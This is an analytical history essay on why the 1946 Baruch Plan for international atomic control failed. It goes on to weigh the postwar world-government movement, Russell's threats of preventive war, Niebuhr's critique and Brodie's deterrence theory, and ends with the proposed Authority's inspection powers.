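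Espionage also reduced what the Americans had to offer. The early stages of the plan were supposed to reward other governments with scientific information, some of which Moscow already had. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets details of the bomb. The United States had also given away a surprising amount in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

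Mistrust alone is a weak explanation for the plan's failure. Governments that trusted each other would hardly have needed an Authority, and inspection was meant to let governments reach an agreement without trust. It is harder to explain why inspection could not do this in 1946.

### What the inspectors might see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, but inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own government attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

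In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can respond to arming by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal deters the first state from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side of the inequality is what the state expects to lose by cheating. *S* is the value that both sides save by having a deal, and therefore the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The cheating state loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, which has probability λ in each period, or if monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which has probability τ. The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating. *G* is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. On both sides of the inequality, δ discounts the future.

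This condition sets a minimum for τ, the quality of the monitoring. A second condition sets a maximum, because the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or start arming itself, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

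Zaidi and Dafoe apply this argument to 1946 and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to Moscow to threaten its existence. A survey of Soviet uranium would have shown where the mines and plants were, and these were the obvious targets for an attack meant to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Several Americans wanted such an attack. Carl Spaatz, the air forces chief who had backed Baruch's penalties, was among the generals who favoured using force before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. In his book *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

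The Soviet Union also had more to hide than most countries. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that censors its press and keeps the relevant factories in military hands, because so little about it is already public. Inspectors there may learn about the condition of the economy or discontent in the army as well as weapons. Soviet officials also did not expect the inspectors to be neutral. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who urged Molotov to take a more active line, thought that any international control organisation would probably be American in reality.

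The Americans faced the same trade-off, though less acutely. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report on disarmament proposals, which concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal anything but would also disclose more American secrets. The CIA recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no other way to be sure the Soviets were complying.

Other features of atomic technology should have made inspection easier to accept. Inspectors have to get close to tell peaceful work from military work, but atomic plants are isolated from most other industry. An inspector who might learn a good deal about a country's tanks and aircraft at a vehicle factory would learn little about them at a reactor. This is one reason many governments later let inspectors into their reactors. Coe and Vaynman add that plants producing fissionable material are typically large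 and few, while a state could turn the material into weapons at any of its military bases. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants were therefore sensible to concentrate on production.

Ore was the problem because a worldwide geological survey could not be limited to a few fenced sites. The survey, which came first in the plan, was probably also the part a secretive government would find hardest to accept.

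Soviet secrecy did not permanently prevent agreement. In the early 1980s, Moscow refused American demands to inspect missile sites anytime, anywhere. In 1987 it signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, with intrusive but much narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. By then, however, both countries had thousands of warheads, and a few hidden missiles mattered much less than a few hidden bombs would have in 1946.

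### The order of the stages

The first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan in the Soviet press was about its stages. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made a similar criticism in a July 1946 letter to the President. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. As Zaidi and Dafoe quote him, Wallace complained that the plan required the Soviets to show both cards at once, after which the Americans would "decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

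A simple illustration shows why it was so difficult to fix this. The numbers are invented. Suppose that Moscow values working international control at 10 and having its own bomb at 6. The worst outcome, which it values at 0, is to open its territory and then see the United States back out. If *p* is the chance that the United States defaults, Moscow signs only if

10(1 − p) + 0p > 6, so p < 40%

Suppose that Washington also values control at 10. It values refusing the deal at 7, because it already has the bomb, and it values giving up its bombs and being cheated at −5. If *q* is the chance that the Soviet Union cheats, Washington signs only if

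10(1 − q) − 5q > 7, so q < 20%

Now consider the date on which the United States gives up its bombs. An earlier date makes *p* smaller, since the Americans have less time to change their minds and fewer bombs to fall back on. But it makes *q* larger. The inspectors have had less time to learn the territory, and a few secret bombs are worth more to a country when nobody else has any. The chances in this table are invented too:

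| American disarmament | Chance of American default | Value of signing to Moscow (needs more than 6) | Chance of Soviet cheating | Value of signing to Washington (needs more than 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 60% | 4: refuses | 10% | 8.5: signs |
| Midway | 45% | 5.5: refuses | 25% | 6.25: refuses |
| Early | 20% | 8: signs | 40% | 4: refuses |

The late date resembles the Baruch Plan and the early one resembles Gromyko's proposal. Neither side would sign if the date were halfway between them. Agreement requires a date on which both conditions hold, and with these figures there is none.

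Better inspection might create such a date by making Soviet cheating less likely no matter when the Americans disarmed. But if the inspectors learned enough to guide an attack, Moscow would have more to lose if the Americans then defaulted. If it valued that outcome at −5 instead of 0, it would sign only if the chance of American default was below about 27 per cent. Inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington could therefore lead Moscow to refuse, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

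The other causes of failure fit the same terms. If Stalin valued his own bomb at 9, he would tolerate only a 10 per cent chance of American default, and if he valued it at 10 or more, no timetable could persuade him to accept the plan. If Washington expected the monopoly to last twenty years, as Groves did, it might value refusal at 9 and would then accept only a less than 7 per cent chance of Soviet cheating, instead of 20 per cent.

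The illustration treats the agreement as a single decision, whereas the purpose of stages was to divide it into smaller ones. Each government could then see whether the other was performing before it took the next step. This works best when the steps are of similar size and a government can reverse them. The United States could stop handing over plants if the Soviet Union misbehaved, but the Soviet Union could not take back a map of its uranium. (The Americans could not take back scientific information either.)

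The timetable may not have been the real obstacle. The UNAEC never settled the terms of the transition, and the two governments never bargained over particular dates. Soviet negotiators objected to the order of the steps, and a fairer order would have removed that objection. But they also objected to foreign ownership and management of atomic plants, which would have come at the end of any timetable.

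### How historians divide the blame

Zaidi and Dafoe rely on Herken's *The Winning Weapon* more than on any other history. Its title comes from the American belief that the bomb would decide disputes with Moscow. Bernstein held both governments responsible, since neither was ready to take the risks that the other required for an agreement. Neither historian had access to the Soviet archives when he first wrote.

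Later historians, including Holloway in his essay for the Wilson Center, could say more about Stalin. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945, and that the Gromyko Plan was propaganda and perhaps also a way of learning more about the American programme. They also think the Americans wanted to make sure that the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed.

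Wu, writing for Congress in 1972, was more interested in how the Americans negotiated. She criticised their excessive reliance on a technical plan and their lack of attention to what the Soviets would require. Herken also shows how badly informed and disorganised American policy was. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think it would have taken much larger changes, such as:

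- a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945;
- fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia;
- rough equality between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces;
- leaders who were far more concerned about the long-term dangers of an arms race;
- a successful American attack on the Soviet atomic programme, or some other way of stopping it by coercion.

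The evidence for their verdict is strong, but it covers American decisions far more fully than Soviet ones, and no document shows Stalin weighing the plan and rejecting it. The causes of the failure also affected one another. The American nuclear monopoly encouraged Stalin to build a bomb, his secrecy made the Americans want more inspection, and the demand for inspection confirmed his suspicions. If an early cause had been different, some of the later ones might have been weaker.

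Stalin's determination to have a bomb looks like the hardest cause of the failure to remove. American reluctance was never tested, and a better timetable could at least have reduced the problem of the stages. But if Stalin valued his own bomb as much as Holloway and others believe, no timetable would have satisfied him. Whether the plan could have succeeded therefore depends on whether anything the Americans did could have changed his mind.

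### If the Americans had approached Stalin before Hiroshima

The best time to approach Stalin would have been during the war against Germany, as Bohr proposed. Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme, so the Americans would have been asking him to give up work he had barely started. Telling him then would also have removed one reason for suspicion, that his allies had hidden the project from him and left him to learn of it from spies.

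Churchill would have been the first obstacle to an early approach to Moscow. Under a 1943 agreement, neither Britain nor the United States could tell a third country about the project without the other's consent. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, Churchill had told Bush that unless the two countries worked together, Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon of international blackmail. He would not have agreed to bring the Russians in, and Roosevelt was little more likely to do so. Craig and Radchenko think Roosevelt was less inclined to cooperate with Moscow at the end of his presidency than Truman was at the start of his, partly because of Churchill's influence. An early approach would therefore have required a different leader in at least one of the two countries, and probably in both.

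It is also unclear what the allies would have offered. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Bohr's memorandum of July 1944 gave no details on verification, stages, raw materials or existing plants. Nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work. Stalin might have taken the disclosure as a sign of good faith, or he might have seen a threat and started his crash programme a year sooner. Either way, he would still have ruled a closed country and distrusted foreign inspectors. An early approach might well have made the later talks less bitter, but it is hard to see how it would have led to an Authority that owned Soviet mines.

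### If Baruch had left the report alone

Acheson and Lilienthal had some reason to think the plan would have done better without Baruch's penalties, since his attack on the veto gave the Soviets an easy argument. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had also stressed the veto issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it later. A negotiator who defended the Acheson–Lilienthal report as it stood would have forced Gromyko to talk about mines, plants and inspectors.

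But Moscow was least willing to concede those things. The original report had much the same order of stages and was stricter about mining, and the Soviet Union kept refusing even after the UNAEC decided that international ownership of mines was not essential. Oppenheimer had doubted from the start that the Soviet system could accommodate the plan, and he wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1948) that success in the short term seemed rather unlikely.

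The plan also needed support at home, since a US treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Truman had chosen Baruch because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Dropping Baruch and his penalties might have made the plan slightly more acceptable to the Soviets, but considerably less acceptable in Washington. The Soviets would probably still have refused, though their reasons would have been easier to see.

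### If the United States had stopped making bombs

Suppose Truman had gone further than Stimson's proposal for a mutual halt and announced a unilateral one in the summer of 1946, while the talks continued. He would have cancelled the Bikini tests, stopped assembling weapons and shut down the plutonium piles, but kept the bombs he had.

This would have answered *Pravda's* question and made the American offer more believable. In the illustration, it would have reduced the risk of American default that Moscow faced. It would have had less effect on Washington's risk, since the United States would still have had some bombs and could have restarted its plants. The United States would have given up fairly little at first. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, its stockpile was still below twenty bombs in 1947 and didn't pass a hundred until 1949. After a one-year halt, it would have had fewer bombs than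 it wanted, but it would still have been the only country with any.

The Soviets would have had trouble confirming the halt, however. They could have seen that there were no tests, but not whether workers at Los Alamos were still assembling weapons. To convince them, the United States would have had to admit foreign inspectors to Oak Ridge and Hanford. The inspectors could have learned how to build the same kinds of plant, which would have been valuable to the Soviet programme because it was copying American methods as far as it could. Washington would then have faced the same dilemma over inspection as Moscow did.

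Truman would also have faced opposition from the generals, who were counting on the bomb to defend Europe, and from a Congress already worried about giving too much away. If Stalin had continued his programme anyway, as Gromyko's later remarks suggest he would have, the halt could not have lasted. Even so, a halt with a time limit was probably the most useful of the three alternatives. Truman could have ordered it without Churchill's consent or a treaty, and reversed it within months if it failed. Stalin would then have had to respond to an American concession rather than a promise.

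## Why did some people say that only a world government could control the bomb?

World federalists argued that no agreement on atomic energy could last while states remained free to fight one another, so they thought the Baruch Plan would eventually have broken down even if Stalin had accepted it. Baruch himself had said that the only real solution was to end war. The federalists wanted states to transfer defined powers to a world government whose law would bind individuals.

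People had proposed a single political authority for all humankind since ancient times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). After the bombing of Hiroshima, supporters had a new argument for the idea, and it had a large American following for about five years.

### The argument from sovereignty

Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* came out in 1945, shortly before Hiroshima. Reves was a Hungarian-born writer and publisher, and his subject was war in general. The Spectator's *The Scapegoat* (1947), a review of the British edition, notes that the book became an immense success only after the bomb fell. Albert Einstein recommended it that November in an article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, which he had dictated to the radio commentator Raymond Swing. Put together, their argument runs:

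1. Sovereign states that are able to fight each other will sooner or later do so, and they will arm for it.
2. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make an atomic bomb.
3. States that are at war, or expect to be, will therefore make bombs again, whatever they have signed.
4. So control of the bomb can last only if war between states ends.
5. Ending war requires a government above the states, with laws that bind individuals and enough force to uphold them.

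The argument started with Reves, who held that wars have a single cause, unregulated contact between sovereign groups. Tribes, cities and feudal lords had all fought until a higher authority took away their power to make war, and nations were only the latest of these groups. On this view it made little difference whether a state was capitalist or communist, or whether its leaders were good or bad. In an article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein agreed that atomic energy "has not created a new problem" and had only made an old one more urgent.

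Both supporters and critics of world government agreed that the secret of the bomb would not last. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who later became the best-known critic of world government, accepted this in *The Atomic Issue* (1945), and The Nation's *Atom Bomb* made the same prediction. Einstein added that Americans were wrong to count on the bomb's cost to preserve their monopoly. He wrote that a country needed men, materials and the decision to use them, not money.

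Federalists thought the Authority would not be enough because two great powers that had accepted it could still go to war with conventional weapons, and each could then seize the atomic plants on its own soil. The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that each would need a year or more after that to make enough bombs to influence the war. The Second World War had lasted six years, so the Authority would have kept atomic bombs out of the opening battles but probably not out of the war.

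The demand for world law that binds individuals came from American history. *The Politics of World Federation* (Baratta, 2004), a history of the movement, traces it to Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the *Federalist Papers* that a union could not work if its laws applied to states rather than to individuals. A league can coerce a disobedient member only by sanctions or war, which harm the whole population, whereas a federal government can arrest the people responsible. Under world law, a court could try the minister who ordered a secret reactor and the engineer who built it.

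But the court's police could arrest a minister only if his government had no army to stop them. States would therefore have had to give up their armies, and the world government would have needed more force than any of them could quickly raise. The Gromyko Plan had also relied on criminal law, but it left enforcement to each government.

The claim that sovereign states are bound to fight is the weakest part of the argument. Many neighbours, such as Norway and Sweden, have never fought each other as sovereign states. Federalists needed only a more modest claim about the great powers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war among them is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years. The chance of avoiding war for *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 per cent over a century. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the chance over a century is about 13 per cent.

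The same arithmetic applies to a world government, because a federation can have a civil war. The case for one therefore depends on whether civil war inside a world federation would be less likely each year than war between states. Einstein acknowledged the danger of civil war but did not estimate either risk.

### Einstein's proposals of 1945 and 1947

In his first article, Einstein said little about a world government's institutions but explained specifically how to found one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would establish it and commit all their military strength to it. Because the Soviets did not have the bomb and distrusted those who did, they would write the first draft of the constitution. Three men, one from each country, would then negotiate the final text. Smaller countries could join afterwards or stay out.

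Einstein did not want to give the secret of the bomb to the United Nations or the Soviet Union first. That would be like an investor giving half his money to a prospective partner, who might use it to start a rival business. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that other scientists disliked this talk of a secret, since they had worked hard to convince the public that it was only a manufacturing process and would not stay secret. Time added that "practical internationalists" were politely silent about the three-man committee.

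Einstein also wanted the world government to intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority, and he named Argentina and Spain. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he excused this because, he said, Russians had little political education and no majority had been capable of carrying out reforms. Isaacson, in *Arms Control*, a chapter of his biography of Einstein, finds this reasoning contorted. Moscow would not have joined without such an exemption, but granting it would have meant that the world government interfered only in countries too weak to refuse.

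By the time Einstein wrote his second article, Gromyko had rejected the American plan and Einstein no longer expected the three powers to act together. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) blamed both sides. He thought the Soviet leaders' stated reasons were pretexts and that they feared their social system could not survive under a higher authority. He also criticised the United States for refusing to renounce first use of the bomb, which suggested to other countries that it regarded the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

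He now proposed to invite the Soviet Union and, if it declined, to go ahead without it. His plan for the partial world government was more detailed than before:

- citizens would elect its representatives by secret ballot, so that these spoke for people and not for governments;
- members would pool their armed forces and keep only local police;
- units from different countries would serve together away from home, as regiments had in the Austro-Hungarian Empire;
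- the government would have no military secrets, and Soviet observers could attend every session;
- no member could secede.

Einstein saw "great peril" in starting without the Soviet Union, because the new body might look like an alliance against it. He relied on openness and a standing invitation to prevent this. These might have reassured a government already inclined to join, but the body would still have combined the armies of nearly every country Moscow feared. Einstein's only democratic test for membership, elections by secret ballot, would have been another obstacle, because Stalin did not allow free elections.

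### Minimal and maximal federalists

Federalists disagreed about how much a world government should do. Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer who had advised Roosevelt's administration, led those who wanted it only to prevent war. In October 1945 he helped organise a conference in Dublin, New Hampshire, which called for a world federal government with limited powers. Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran who had lost an eye in the Pacific war, made the same case in his book *Peace or Anarchy* (1947). He was the first president of the United World Federalists, the main American federalist organisation.

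A committee at the University of Chicago wanted much more. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, chaired it, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian professor of literature, was its secretary. Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948), in *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, argued in their preamble that peace depends on justice, so that a government without the power to do justice could not keep the peace. The two camps would have transferred quite different powers:

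| Subject | Minimal: Clark and Meyer | Maximal: the Chicago draft |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | A world force; states keep only police | Federal forces; limits on the weapons and militias that states keep |
| Atomic energy | Inspection and control of work that could lead to a bomb | Control of weapons; energy in general is the common property of humanity |
| Law | Binds individuals on armaments and aggression | Binds states and individuals across all the government's powers, including human rights |
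| Revenue | Enough to pay for keeping the peace | Federal taxes and a planned budget |
| Money and trade | Left to states | A world bank, money and credit; regulation of commerce, transport and communications |
| Migration | Left to states | Supervision and approval of national laws |
| Conflict inside a state | Left to states | Intervention where it affects world peace and justice |

*World Government*, a March 1948 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, called the Chicago scheme a "full" world government. It compared a limited world government to the United States in 1787, when the states guarded their rights and gave the central government only specific powers. The comparison was meant to reassure, but the federal government's powers had grown enormously since then. This raises the question of whether an Authority confined to atomic energy would have grown in the same way.

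The minimal federalists had the stronger argument about consent. Each added power gave some government another reason to refuse, and few American senators would have let a foreign majority approve their immigration laws. But Clark's scheme would have taken away every state's army, which was most of what a government like Stalin's wanted to keep. The maximal federalists had a good reply about fairness. A world government that could only keep order would in practice have used force to protect the existing distribution of land and wealth, including the colonial empires, so poor countries would have had little reason to support it.

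Clark eventually moved closer to their view. He and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn published the fullest version of his plan, *World Peace through World Law*, in 1958, and it came to include a development agency for poorer countries. Einstein preferred a government confined to security, but he thought that experience might show it needed some economic powers, since economic crises could lead to war.

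Both camps had difficulty with representation. The Chicago draft provided for a Federal Convention with one elected delegate for every million people. The United States, with nearly 150 million people in 1948, would have had about 6 per cent of the seats. To keep the most populous countries from dominating, Hutchins and colleagues divided the world into nine regions, each with nine seats on a legislative council, and added eighteen members who could come from anywhere. Clark and Sohn wanted to weight votes by population but cap the largest countries' votes. Under either plan, Americans would have been a small minority in the body that controlled the world's only major army.

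Some socialists thought that both camps had the wrong remedy. Draper (1949), an American Marxist, complained that the federalists had taken world government out of the socialist programme and made it their only goal. He believed that capitalism caused wars and that changing constitutions would not end them. Einstein had already answered this argument in 1947, writing that the struggle for power between East and West would probably go on even if every Western country became socialist but kept its sovereignty. The break between communist Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union in 1948 gave his view some support.

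### Russell and the threat of war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell accepted the argument for world government and was readier than most to use force to achieve it. Before Japan surrendered, he wrote an article in favor of forcing such a government on the world. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he proposed that the United States lead an alliance of willing countries and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow refused, the alliance should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war. Russell expected the Soviets to give way because only one side had the bomb. He also thought war was bound to come eventually without a world government, and would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons.

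In November 1948 Bertrand Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet policy did not change, the West would have three choices: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack. Russell protested that he had not called for immediate war, and in the 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive one. But in a 1948 letter, later published by its recipient, he had written that a war would be worthwhile even if it did terrible harm. In a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had supported preventive war. He later said that he had forgotten his earlier statements and was amazed when he reread them.

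Russell's defenders distinguish between a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, and a conditional threat, which the other side can avoid by agreeing to terms. Most of what Russell published in those years proposed a conditional threat. The distinction matters morally, since he hoped that nobody would have to fight, but it mattered less in practice. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and if Stalin had refused, the Americans would have had to attack or back down. Russell acknowledged this in the 1959 interview, saying that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

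He also overestimated the threat. The American stockpile was still small, though this was secret. It could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but the Soviet army might have occupied much of western Europe in response.

Blitz, a philosopher who studied Einstein's notes on one of Russell's 1947 articles, finds that the two men disagreed about the roles of the United States and the Soviet Union. Einstein thought that trying to frighten the Soviets into accepting control only made them more hostile. He also argued that a world government produced by war would rest on the victor's army and could survive only through "the permanent militarization of the human race". This seems right as a criticism of Russell, because a Soviet government that joined under threat would have had good reason to cheat, and its partners would have had to police it indefinitely. The two men later settled their differences,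 and in 1955 they issued a joint manifesto against nuclear war.

### How large was the movement?

The bomb divided American internationalists. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, recalled that the peace movement had united behind the United Nations in the summer of 1945, when the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The bombing of Hiroshima less than two weeks later reopened the old arguments. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in October in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World". Supporters of the United Nations were dismayed, and a writer in *Atomic Bomb* doubted that it was wise to discredit the organisation before it had begun to function.

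In August 1946 Gallup asked Americans whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including their own. About 54 per cent said yes and 24 per cent said no. A year later, about 56 per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. These answers probably overstate support for any actual plan, since the question did not mention taxes, foreign police or how many votes the United States would have.

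Far fewer people joined. Several smaller groups formed the United World Federalists in February 1947, and Baratta puts its peak membership at 47,000 in 1949, or roughly one American in 3,000. The international movement claimed 151,000 members in 22 countries the following year. But the cause had influential supporters. Time reported that even Charles Lindbergh, the aviator and former isolationist, had telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was, because he might be for it. Hutchins told him to call back in about two years, when the Chicago draft would be ready.

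The movement's greatest success in Washington was House Concurrent Resolution 64 of 1949, which declared that a fundamental objective of American foreign policy should be to develop the United Nations into a world federation. It had 111 sponsors, about a quarter of the House, including John F. Kennedy. House committees held hearings on such proposals in 1948 and 1949, and the Senate followed in 1950. The State Department opposed the proposals, and Congress never passed one. A concurrent resolution would have expressed only the opinion of Congress and would not have bound the President.

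Support fell quickly once the Korean War began in June 1950. Americans were fighting a communist army, and critics accused the federalists of disloyalty. Several state legislatures that had endorsed world federation withdrew their resolutions. The Chicago committee stopped publishing its journal in 1951 and, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, never wrote a second draft of its constitution. Meyer joined the Central Intelligence Agency the same year. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes for control could win wide support in these years, but that this support was often tenuous, as it was for the federalists. Scholars returned to the idea only after the Cold War. Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) connects its revival to problems that every state wants solved but would rather leave to others.

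### Niebuhr: government needs a community

Niebuhr made the most influential case against world government in *The Illusion of World Government* (April 1949), reprinted in part in Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?* (2017). He argued that a constitution cannot create the community it is supposed to govern. People mostly obey the law because they already feel they belong together, and a government can use force against a few lawbreakers but not against half its population. The Americans of 1787 had fought a war together and shared a language and legal tradition before they wrote their Constitution, but the world of 1949 had no such bonds. Niebuhr thought fear of the bomb would not create them either, because peoples had united against a common enemy but never because they feared each other.

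Oppenheimer had raised a related difficulty in the autumn of 1945, in reply to a letter from Einstein saying that peace was unthinkable without a government that could enforce law on individuals. According to Isaacson, Oppenheimer replied that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it was to establish federal authority over societies with profoundly different values. Isaacson points out that the example can support Einstein too, because the Civil War showed how dangerous it was for states with different values to have their own armies. Baratta counts Oppenheimer among the supporters of world federation despite this objection, so his doubts may have been about timing.

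Federalists replied that law helps to create a community as well as depending on one, because people who live under the same courts for a few generations come to think of themselves as fellow citizens. The minimal federalists could add that their government needed a weaker sense of community than a national one, because it would not tax people heavily or tell them how to live. The reply has some force, since Switzerland and India hold together peoples with different languages and religions.

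Borgese gave a bolder answer in a discussion with his colleague Mortimer Adler, which appears in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023). He said of world government, "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible." This does not follow, because a patient may need a medicine that nobody has invented. Niebuhr could have accepted everything Reves and Einstein wrote about the cause of war and still held that people in 1949 could not remove it. The federalists' reply about law and community was better, but the process it describes takes generations, and they were proposing world government as an urgent remedy.

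### The Soviet scientists: world government means American rule

In November 1947 four leading Soviet scientists, including the president of the Academy of Sciences, published an open letter to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. They told him that he was supporting a fad that helped the enemies of peace (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948, reprinted in an American pamphlet as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions*). Isaacson quotes their central charge, that world government was "a flamboyant signboard for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies". They objected especially to his proposal to proceed without the Soviet Union.

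Einstein's reply appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and in the same pamphlet. He warned the scientists against blaming capitalism for every social evil or expecting socialism to cure them all. He wrote that any government could become a tyranny, and that the danger was greater where the government controlled the schools, the newspapers and every citizen's livelihood as well as the army. He supported world government because he saw no other way to prevent total destruction, and he thought preventing it had to come before any other aim.

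The scientists were writing under Stalin and could hardly have published a different view. But part of their complaint did not depend on communist doctrine. The Soviet Union already faced a Western majority in the General Assembly. An elected world legislature would probably have had a similar majority, and it would also have commanded an army. Einstein's openness and his pooled regiments would not have changed that majority. Russell had said plainly that the United States should lead. Many Americans had the opposite fear. Congressman John Rankin of Mississippi told the House that Einstein's plan was "simply carrying out the Communist line".

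### Brodie: fear of retaliation could keep the peace

Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, questioned whether peace required either an Authority or a world government. In February 1946 he, Wolfers and other colleagues circulated a draft book, *Atomic Power and World Order*, which they published later that year as *The Absolute Weapon*. Brodie argued that a government would not start an atomic war if it expected to lose its own cities in return, even if it could destroy the other side's cities first. He wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them. The first step was to make sure that enough weapons and crews would survive a surprise attack to strike back.

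This challenged the first step of the federalists' argument. Reves had assumed that sovereign states would go on fighting as they always had, but the bomb itself might have changed their behaviour. Brodie's approach was also much more practical because it required no treaty, inspectors or Soviet consent. A country could protect its own retaliatory force and rely on its rivals to see that an attack would bring retaliation.

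Einstein accepted part of the case for deterrence. In 1947 he wrote that the United States had to make and stockpile bombs to deter an atomic attack, and that a future United Nations force should have them for the same purpose. But he considered deterrence only a stopgap, and he thought fear could also push a government into a preventive war. Franck's committee had made a similar objection in 1945. The objection was serious while retaliatory forces were few and exposed, but missile submarines, which are very hard to find, later made a first strike much less attractive.

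No country has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945, which supports Brodie more than Reves, but eighty years is a short test. If the risk of atomic war were 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would be less than 2 per cent, so the risk has probably been lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 45 per cent, so the record alone cannot rule out a risk that high, even though it would make deterrence likely to fail within another century.

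## How much power would an authority limited to atomic energy have needed?

The Atomic Development Authority would have required more of governments than Brodie's deterrence, which needed no treaty, but less than the federalists' proposals, which would have taken away national armies. The plan's supporters presented it as limited because it covered only atomic energy, but a government deciding whether to join would also have wanted to know how much the Authority could do on its territory.

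An authority's breadth is the number of subjects it governs. Its depth is what it can do within each subject, from giving advice, through inspection and ownership, to using force. Breadth and depth are separate, so an authority can have either without the other.

| Body | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | International mail | Sets rules; states run their own post offices |
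| Soviet control commission, proposed in 1947 | Atomic energy | Inspects and recommends; states keep their mines and plants |
| Atomic Development Authority | Atomic energy | Controls the ore, runs the dangerous plants, licenses the rest and surveys national territory, but has no army |
| Clark and Meyer's world government | Armaments and war | Binds individuals and commands the only large army |
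| Chicago draft | Most of what a federal government does | Makes laws, levies taxes and commands an army |

The Authority would therefore have had a narrow remit, but far more power within it than any existing international body. Its powers resembled those of the American atomic commission, to which Congress gave ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, and of nearly all the plants that produced it, in August 1946. But unlike the American commission, which governed companies with the backing of a state, the Authority would have governed states.

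The Authority's limits were also less firm than they looked. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to be able to own property, mine, manufacture, license, inspect, sell and carry on "any other necessary operations". Similar wording in the US Constitution, which lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, had helped the federal government to grow. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, so that centralisation would not "make the price of security seem too high". But they also wanted a plan that governments could easily extend, and they hoped that cooperation on atomic energy would set a pattern for other fields.

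### Entry to national territory

Uranium could be almost anywhere, so an authority that governed only uranium would still have needed access to whole countries. The consultants hoped to narrow this access over time, but the only procedural limit they suggested was court approval for visits to some suspect sites.

The UNAEC's second report, of September 1947, was more detailed. It proposed that nations grant the agency a right to inspect any part of their territory, subject to procedural limits. The agency could fly routine surveys over areas known to contain ore, spot surveys over other areas, and further flights if it suspected secret work. Military reservations would not be exempt. To search private or restricted places for secret activities, the agency might need a warrant or the special consent of the nation concerned. The commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949)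 shows how much of the report dealt with these rights and their limits.

Warrants would have limited how the agency could enter without permanently closing any part of a country to it. Most democracies limit their own police in the same way. A warrant would have protected a company from an inspector who was merely curious about its business, and given the agency a record of its reasons if the government later complained of harassment.

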